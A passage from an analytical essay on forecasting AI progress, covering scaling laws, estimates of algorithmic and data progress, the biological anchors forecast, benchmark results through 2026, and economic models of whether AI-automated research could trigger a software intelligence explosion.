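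Wu and colleagues also asked some questions before anyone knew the answers, which avoids this problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6%. They asked the models when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that level in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. A single example can't establish a general bias, but forecasters who consult a language model about AI progress should check whether the dates it predicts are later than the recent trend implies.

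### What patents and citations leave out

Networks are best at predicting outcomes in which many small decisions average out, such as the yearly number of patents in a field. They are much worse at predicting which particular idea will succeed, and they can't predict anything about a new field, because it has no links yet. The most important papers may be especially hard to identify in advance. *PreScience* (2026), which announces a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, reports that highly cited papers were consistently the hardest to predict.

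The data also have biases. A change in the law or in patent-office policy can raise or lower patent counts even if invention hasn't changed. If such a change affects several related fields at once, the shift in their counts may look like knowledge spreading between them in a network model.

A patent's technology codes cover only what is new about an invention, not everything it uses. A machine for copying DNA may depend on a computer to control its temperature, but if that control isn't new, the patent needs no code for computing. Codes therefore tend to leave out a field's dependence on mature, widely used tools. If one of those tools suddenly improved, a forecaster who relied on the codes might not see which fields would benefit.

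Citations measure attention, which only partly reflects importance, and they take time to accumulate. Ajith and colleagues counted each paper's citations over its first 12 months, which favours work that other researchers can use immediately. A paper that becomes important after five years would look like a failure in their data. Methods that companies keep secret appear in neither patents nor papers, so a field can seem to stall in both while it is advancing.

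## Judging whether a technique will keep scaling

Since progress may not show up in patents and papers, a forecaster who suspects that a technique is nearing its limits has to look directly at its inputs and outputs. A technique keeps scaling if adding more of the same input continues to improve the output at the earlier rate. The question "Will language models keep scaling?" can't be answered without specifying the input, the output and the range. The input could be the computing power used in training, the computing power used to answer each question, the amount of text, or money. The output could be prediction error, a test score or finished work. The range could be the next tenfold increase in the input or the next millionfold increase.

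In 2025, AI progress appeared to have slowed when measured by the size of training runs, but not when measured by yearly gains in ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines from late 2024 that scaling was dead. Companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, then disappointed many people. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. But the forum post *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that progress had sped up, because developers had found that models do better when they use more computing power on each answer.

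### Scaling laws and what they cost

AI scaling laws relate a model's error to the resources that went into training it. The error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. In a 2020 study by OpenAI, the loss fell as a power of the computing power C:

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. Toby Ord highlights this requirement in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). The same study implies that a halving takes about 2,000 times as much data or 8,000 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord pointed out that developers have already achieved one halving. A second would take another millionfold increase in computing power, and Ord doubts that a third is possible.

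Each doubling of computing power cuts the loss by only about 3.4%, whereas solar panel prices fell 23% with each doubling of production under Wright's law. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much computing power as the model before, which under this scaling law would lower the loss by only 19% each time. The exponent held over many orders of magnitude, but it is so small that large reductions in loss require enormous increases in computing power.

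The factor of a million depends on what counts as error. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the unavoidable part at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest, with an exponent of 0.093. With that exponent, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much computing power. They also cite an exponent of 0.154 from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, which used different data, and with that exponent the factor is about 90. But no amount of computing power could halve the total loss from 3 to 1.5, because 1.5 is below the unavoidable 1.9.

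Developers paid anyway because they could spend thousands of times more, and because they expected the value of a better model to rise much faster than its technical quality. On Ord's account, yearly progress has been impressive but poor relative to the money spent. A forecaster who extends the yearly trend is therefore assuming that spending will keep growing.

### From lower error to useful ability

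Halving a technique's error rate can be almost useless or very useful, depending on the starting rate. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. Halving the error rate per step from 10% to 5% raises the chance of success from about 0.003% to 0.6%, which hardly anyone would notice. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance from 37% to 61%.

Such thresholds also affect how much an expensive answer is worth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, points out that a $100,000 query could be a bargain if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not, although its author was unsure whether this happens in practice. Other useful abilities take about as much computing power to improve as the loss does. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it showed that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose linearly with the logarithm of computing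 power, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power by the same factor.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score. In an experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), training with the later NeoX recipe produced better predictions of held-out text than the older GPT-2 recipe, but worse scores on a set of question-answering tests at the largest budget. Patel and Han suspect noise in the tests. Either way, a forecaster who has extended a scaling law still needs to estimate how loss relates to performance on the tasks people care about, and there is much less data on that relationship.

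### What a plateau means in each model

In a single-line model, a technique continues along its curve, and the forecaster mainly has to predict how fast the input will grow. If developers raise computing power fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years. In this model, a plateau means that the input has stopped growing or that the technology is near a ceiling.

In a search model, a plateau may only mean that researchers have made the easy discoveries in one branch. The shift from longer training to longer thinking looks like the start of another branch, but forecasters could not have predicted when it would happen from the record of pretraining.

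In a network model, a technique may not work until a complementary part is in place. For example, Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, began to work for language models partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward on their first attempts. A model that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from. Someone who had tested the method on a weak model such as GPT-2 would probably have seen no improvement and wrongly concluded that the method did not scale.

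### Where AI's software gains came from

Computing power explains only part of past progress, because better algorithms and data let the same chips produce a better model. Researchers usually measure this software progress by how fast it reduces the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If the requirement drops to a third, one chip can do what used to take three. "Effective compute" is the actual computing power multiplied by that gain, which is three in this example.

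In an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho collected estimates of algorithmic progress whose error bars ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own guess was about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three better-known estimates are all roughly three- to fourfold a year, but goes on to question them. The data are poor because developers often keep their training computation secret and each test becomes too easy for new models within a few years. For example, GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the computing power, which, taken literally and compounded over a year, implies an implausible 240-million-fold improvement.

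Even a tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to believe. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 from the published record. Gundlach and colleagues looked for these gains by experiment. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

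They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases, so its advantage grows with scale. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 gained from scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, which suggests that those improvements reduce the computation needed by about the same factor at any size.

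Extending the lines to about 10^22 arithmetic operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest training runs, gives these gains since 2012:

| Change | Reduction in computation needed |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

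The first two changes account for 88% of the total if every doubling counts equally. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the total would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. Small developers have therefore gained far less from a decade of algorithmic improvements than the largest companies have.

The 352-fold figure comes from extending a line about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which stopped below 10^17 operations, so a small error in the line's slope would change the figure a lot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier allowed for changing slopes in one version of their analysis and found the effect negligible. But their data came from models that differed in many ways at once, while Gundlach and colleagues held everything else fixed. The controlled experiment is therefore better evidence that slopes can differ, but it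 is weak evidence of how much they differed at the frontier.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that growth in scale accounts for more than 100% of the rise in the best benchmark scores. Among small models that reach a fixed score, industry-wide methods and company-specific methods contribute about equally.

Drawing on Millidge's essay, Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and then to text that other models write for training. A small model can also learn from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation, though the 3% leaves out the computation used to train the larger model.

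To test the argument, Patel and Han took a typical training recipe and a public body of text from each period between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, newer data cut the computation needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

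They warn that small models may benefit most from clean data, because they have no capacity to waste, and that this measure misses another benefit of recipes. Many recipes stopped large training runs from breaking down, which made more computing power usable. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers a check at about 5,000 times the scale. In models with 8 billion parameters, the choice among three bodies of text moved the average score from 53 to 60, a larger effect than that of the design change being tested. So data still matters in much larger models, although the paper compares it with only one design change.

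Ho doubts that either explanation is enough on its own. Abilities kept improving during a year when training computation hardly grew, and better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale do.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

Suppose software improves tenfold in a decade through ideas that arrive at random. If 100 ideas each added 2.3%, the next decade would probably bring between 90 and 110 more, for a gain of 8- to 12-fold. If two ideas each contributed a factor of 3.2, the next decade would have a 14% chance of bringing no such idea and a 32% chance of bringing three or more. The past average is the same in both cases, but only the first supports a confident forecast.

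When a large idea's value grows with scale, apparent software progress depends partly on how fast computing power grows. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, today's transformers seem to gain about 63% a year on the LSTM even if nobody invents anything, because developers train them with about four times as much computation each year. The same models make no progress when measured against an ordinary transformer. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, the apparent gain over the LSTM would drop to about 15%. A forecaster who treats software and computing power as independent trends would wrongly expect software progress to continue at the same rate even if growth in computing power slowed.

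This dependence on scale may be less strict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If computing power had been fixed, they might have looked for and found methods that work at a fixed size. Improving data might also require less growth in computing power, though nobody has measured whether the value of better data depends on scale too.

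Small experiments can mislead forecasters in either direction about how well a technique will scale. The transformer's lead would have looked modest in a small experiment, and some method that nobody uses today could look worse than its rivals at small scale and overtake them later. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, said many innovations look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones.

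### The dispute over new paradigms

Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and expects a return to research, "just with big computers". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* surveys the alternatives they and others are pursuing. LeCun's company works on "world models", which learn to predict what follows from an action. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, wants systems that learn entirely from their own experience.

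Their best argument is that current systems need far more experience than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. Since people manage with so little, a more efficient way of learning must exist, as Ord also argues. But this doesn't show that AI needs it, because a company that can log 200 million miles gets a driver it can copy into every car.

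Researchers also disagree about whether predicting text can produce an understanding of the world. A small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal picture of the board. Another model gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York City even though its internal map contained impossible streets, so good answers don't prove that a model has an accurate picture of the world.

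According to Transformer, most leading researchers expect more data and computing power to keep improving models in the near future. This is compatible with LeCun's claim, which concerns a different output over a longer period. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even if AI needs a new idea to keep progressing, the trend might barely change. New paradigms have typically let scaling continue after an old one stopped improving with scale. Companies have little reason to gamble on a replacement while language models are still improving this way. If that stops, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals, and then progress at the old pace from where language models stopped. Much of the five years between the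 transformer and ChatGPT went into building up scale, and the data centres now exist.

This is the case in which successive S-curves add up to a straight line, and it depends on the next technique being ready when the current one levels off. The prediction of months of confusion appears to conflict with Alexander's use of Lindy's law in the same post, which gives only a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years. Both can be true if a smaller advance is enough to keep progress going. Letting models think longer was such an advance, and it arrived at about the time that gains from pretraining began to fall short of expectations.

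A larger change, to a new paradigm, would still use the existing chips but might need different data. World models, for example, need video of people doing ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text, and startups now pay people to film themselves cooking with cameras strapped to their heads. The trend could also jump instead of resuming, if someone found a design with much better returns to scale and ran it in data centres built for a worse one. Alexander's argument is a good reason not to add decades to a forecast just because language models may fall short, but it is a weaker reason to expect no gap in the trend.

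### The biological anchors forecast

The best-documented forecast built on scaling is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much training computation transformative AI would need by comparing it with quantities in nature, such as the computation a human brain performs, and then projected when a developer could afford that much effective compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

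Alexander reviewed the forecast this year in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of the error came from one input, the rate of software improvement. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. Cotra's assumptions about spending and chip prices were much closer. Overall, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

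This gap in growth rates compounds each year. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the software figure would reduce the 22 years to 13.

The low figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of only 68% a year. Cotra then assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. Cotra acknowledged in the report that software was the part she had researched least. The report used a single value where a wide range was appropriate, so it gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

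One number may not explain everything. Tom Davidson's 2023 model built on Cotra's. In John Crox's update of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, faster growth in computing power and software moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also had to assume that the AI systems of 2024 could already do around 2.5% of AI research tasks.

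Critics blame the forecast's method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that longer thinking changed the relation between training computation and ability, the one thing the forecast relied on. A reader replied there that the gain is small compared with the orders of magnitude that pretraining supplied, and that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person. Another reader, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, suspected that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, so a higher software figure would have led to an offsetting change elsewhere. Alexander answered that Cotra had almost no other study to choose from. Nobody can test the suspicion, but it is a reason to write down a model's inputs before running it.

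If much of the measured software progress came from running a few ideas at larger scale, the corrected figure of 200% a year depended on the growth in computing power that Cotra's report was also forecasting. In that case, Cotra could not have looked the figure up and extended it as a separate trend. The retrospective also covers only the forecast's inputs, because the forecast event has not happened.

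### Predictions of a wall and the scores since

Forecasters kept underestimating AI in 2026, even when they expected rapid progress. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. As late as May 2026, a Manifold prediction market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, put most of the probability on a best score between 60% and 80% by the end of the year, and 4% on a score of 90% or more. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the test saturated.

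Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, rose even faster. Soon after the benchmark launched in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers the next jump in scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) give later scores on the standard setup, and the ARC Prize results page lists higher ones for setups that suit a particular developer's models.

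| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

These results show that AI in general had not stalled in 2024 or 2025, but they are little evidence about pretraining, the technique those headlines were about. The newer models combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, better data and longer thinking, and we can't tell from a score how much each contributed. Pretraining could therefore have slowed while the scores rose. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning.

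The setup can affect a score as much as the model does, so part of any jump between two rows of the table may come from the software around the models. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when that software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and the better run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. After Opus 5 set its record, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol could beat it with two different settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the test, acknowledged "a potential parity issue".

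Developers can also train for the tests that people watch, which would make progress on measurable tasks look like progress on everything. A test stops being informative once models approach 100%, because a slightly better model and one ten times better could get the same score. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, so that test is still far from this limit.

### Signs that a technique is running out

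The most direct sign that a technique's scaling is slowing is a large training run that ends with a higher loss than the one predicted from smaller runs. With an exponent of 0.093, ten times as much computing power should cut the removable loss by 19%. If it cut that loss by only 10%, the exponent would have halved, and the next halving of the removable loss would take nearly 4 million times as much computing power instead of 1,700. Companies see this evidence long before outsiders, who have to infer it, for instance from a developer's decision to stop building larger models.

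That inference can be wrong, because a developer may move its money when something else becomes a better investment. Spending on reinforcement learning for language models started from almost nothing, so early increases were cheap but could continue for only a limited time. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, leading companies said in early 2025 that they could keep up their rate of increase for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing capacity.

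Forecasters can treat a shortage of any input as a warning, even without access to company secrets. Most of the texts that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web archive, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so many times. A forum post that shared Millidge's essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, includes a forecast that data will run out between 2028 and 2031 unless model-written text can replace it. Crox expects growth in computing power to be hard to sustain after about 2030, when a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for its next generation of models.

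Comparing new ideas with the best current method reveals more than comparing them with an old one. If they keep beating the LSTM by a growing margin but no longer beat last year's transformer, the growing margin comes only from increased scale. It is also a bad sign if improvements that work in small experiments increasingly vanish in large ones.

To measure useful ability, a forecaster can track the cost of solving a fixed set of fresh, difficult problems. If each new model solves more of them on the same budget, the approach as a whole is still improving, whether or not pretraining is. If models solve more only when the budget grows, the gains come from spending and will end when an answer costs more than it is worth.

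## Forecasting AI progress when AI does the research

Most forecasting models assume that research effort comes from people and budgets, not from the technology itself. This no longer holds for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on how much of its research is now done by AI. AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

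If AI comes to do all AI research, every improvement in AI software will also enlarge the research workforce, which will then improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is acceleration that this loop sustains by itself, without any growth in computing hardware. Chan and colleagues think the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but that newer systems are probably getting close.

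### The threshold at r = 1

In the idea production equation, the growth rate of a technology is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by its efficiency, and suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effective research effort R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives:

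growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. Each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Progress slows if r is below 1, and growth stays exponential if r is exactly 1.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 7%. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%. Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

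Another way to see the threshold is to compare the effort that steady growth requires with the effort that automation supplies. To keep growth steady, effort must increase by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time quality doubles. Full automation supplies 100% more effort per doubling, which is more than the 78% needed when r is 1.2 but less than the 152% needed when r is 0.75.

Even a 7% rise per doubling makes each doubling take less time than the last. If the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into about seven and a half years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, so r must eventually fall below 1.

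For computer chips, r is about 5, yet chip design never exploded in this way. Better chips improved the tools that engineers use to design the next ones, but people still did most of the research. Steady growth in density needed only about 15% more research effort per doubling, and the industry got it by hiring more people. If effort had doubled whenever density did, each doubling would have raised the growth rate by 74%, and density would have headed for infinity in under five years. A new chip also takes years to reach production, whereas an AI company can start using better software almost at once.

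### Estimates of r for AI research

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill used the volume of published research as a proxy for effort and measured progress by the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. They also made a rougher estimate for language models, measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. That effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency, so their estimate of r was just below 1.

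*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several published estimates with a new one based on staff growth at leading AI companies. The published estimates include a range of 1 to 4 from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and a figure for computer vision from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

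| Field | Measure of effort or source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Publications | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Computer vision | Publications | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Publications | 1.2 | 0.4–2.7 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | not given |
| Computer vision | Forethought's estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Leading AI systems | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
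| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. That range, which is for language models and uses publications to measure research effort, still assumes that the data measure the right things, which Ho and Whitfill doubted. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision, but a count of papers on language misses the people who developed them. Counting only company staff misses academics, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady, even though the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

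Chan and colleagues also note that most estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can operate one. The estimates also come from a period when computing power grew rapidly. If some software improvements help only at larger scale, as the transformer seems to, then r would be lower with fixed hardware. Leaving out improvements made after a model's main training understates software progress and so lowers the estimate of r.

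### What these values would imply

To estimate how fast an explosion might be, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%. They assumed that software improvements alone currently double efficiency every 4.5 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

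A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill called such values unrealistic and had more confidence in r, the ratio of λ to β. But the pace of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β. If r were still about 1.4 but λ were 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. A forecaster who knew r exactly could therefore still be wrong about the timing by a factor of two.

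Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

The switch to automated research could also cause a sudden jump. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to estimate a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty in either direction. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

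If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people, the idea production equation with a λ of 0.6 implies that progress would immediately become 250 times as fast. There is little reason to trust the equation here, because economists have tested it mainly on research effort that grew by a few percent a year. Researchers have built other models to try to work out what would limit such a large workforce.

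### Computing power for experiments

AIs that do research need chips both to think and to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu treat research effort as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments. In their model, whether limited computing power prevents an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

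If σ is above 1, clever planning can replace experiments, and the threshold stays at r = 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

If σ is exactly 1, the threshold depends on how much weight computing power has in research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that weight at about two thirds, based on OpenAI's spending. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise effective effort by only 26%. This is equivalent to dividing r by three, which would put all their estimates of r below 1.

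Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and they measured how far the companies shifted towards it. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that computing power and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. They then assumed that useful experiments must grow in size along with the largest models, so that the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

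Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments each company could run is therefore constant in their data, which makes the −0.10 especially doubtful. The 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

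A ceiling on effort might still allow a large burst of progress. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If thinking and experiments start with equal weight, the exact ceiling is 2^5, or 32. Suppose λ and β are both 1, software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, and effort suddenly jumps to that ceiling. Software would become 32 times as good in about six months, instead of 22 months at today's pace. By then, its growth rate would have fallen back to today's.

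The ceiling may not be fixed either, because better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many researchers, both inputs have doubled and the threshold returns to r = 1, even when experiments and researchers can't replace each other. This can't happen in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, where an experiment at 1% of the scale of the largest training run always takes 1% as much compute as that run, however efficient the software is.

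The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. There is evidence that they often mislead. For example, many innovations looked good in small runs but disappointed in large ones. However, AIs doing the research might learn to extrapolate better than people do. If experiments a thousandth as large became informative enough, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. That would be a one-off gain, though, and extrapolation would have to keep improving to get past the limit permanently.

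### Limits on parallel work

Even with plenty of chips, a company might not be able to use millions of AI researchers at once. Trammell argues that effective effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that divides up their work and combines the results, such as tools for coordinating teams of AI agents. In the standard equation, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time, however short, which can't be right.

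A training run is a series of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods make a single run shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AIs doing research should be better at this than people in some ways, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-off jump in how many researchers can work together.

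Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This lack of variety already seems to affect AI research, since nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments produced similar ideas. But Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

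After the jump, growth depends on how fast the limit on the number of agents that can usefully work together rises. In the earlier example, with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, steady growth needs 78% more effort for each doubling of quality. If this limit rises by 90% per doubling, the growth rate rises by 4% each time instead of 7%. If it rises by 78%, growth stays exponential. If it rises by only 50%, the growth rate falls by 10% each time.

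In Trammell's model, an explosion still can't happen if software improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster improvement is no longer enough to guarantee one. Nobody has measured how fast the limit on parallel work rises.

### The time each round takes

The standard equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company designs and trains a model, then uses it to help develop the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

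If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. However large the gain from each round, this rules out the standard equation's prediction that software quality becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, quality might double in one round, rise fourfold in the next and 16-fold in the one after.

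Quality can become infinite by a certain date only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit before it. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit within two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not fit before any date, because their total length grows without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the sum of the improvements also grows without limit.

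Few people in the field expect anything to become infinite, but generation time also limits more modest forecasts. According to Chan and colleagues, the longest training runs take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software would have to double in quality every two weeks, so a three-month run would have to improve it about 100-fold. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

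Ord thinks some loops can be very fast. An AI agent might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. This could still be dangerous, because a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

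Ord's analysis also weakens what a forecaster can conclude from a single measurement of r. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, ability would never become infinite. Whether it does depends on the whole future path, and a measurement covers only part of it. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Its threshold is also 1, but its other values are not comparable with those in the table.)

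### Capability and efficiency

Forecasters who count AI researchers assume that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

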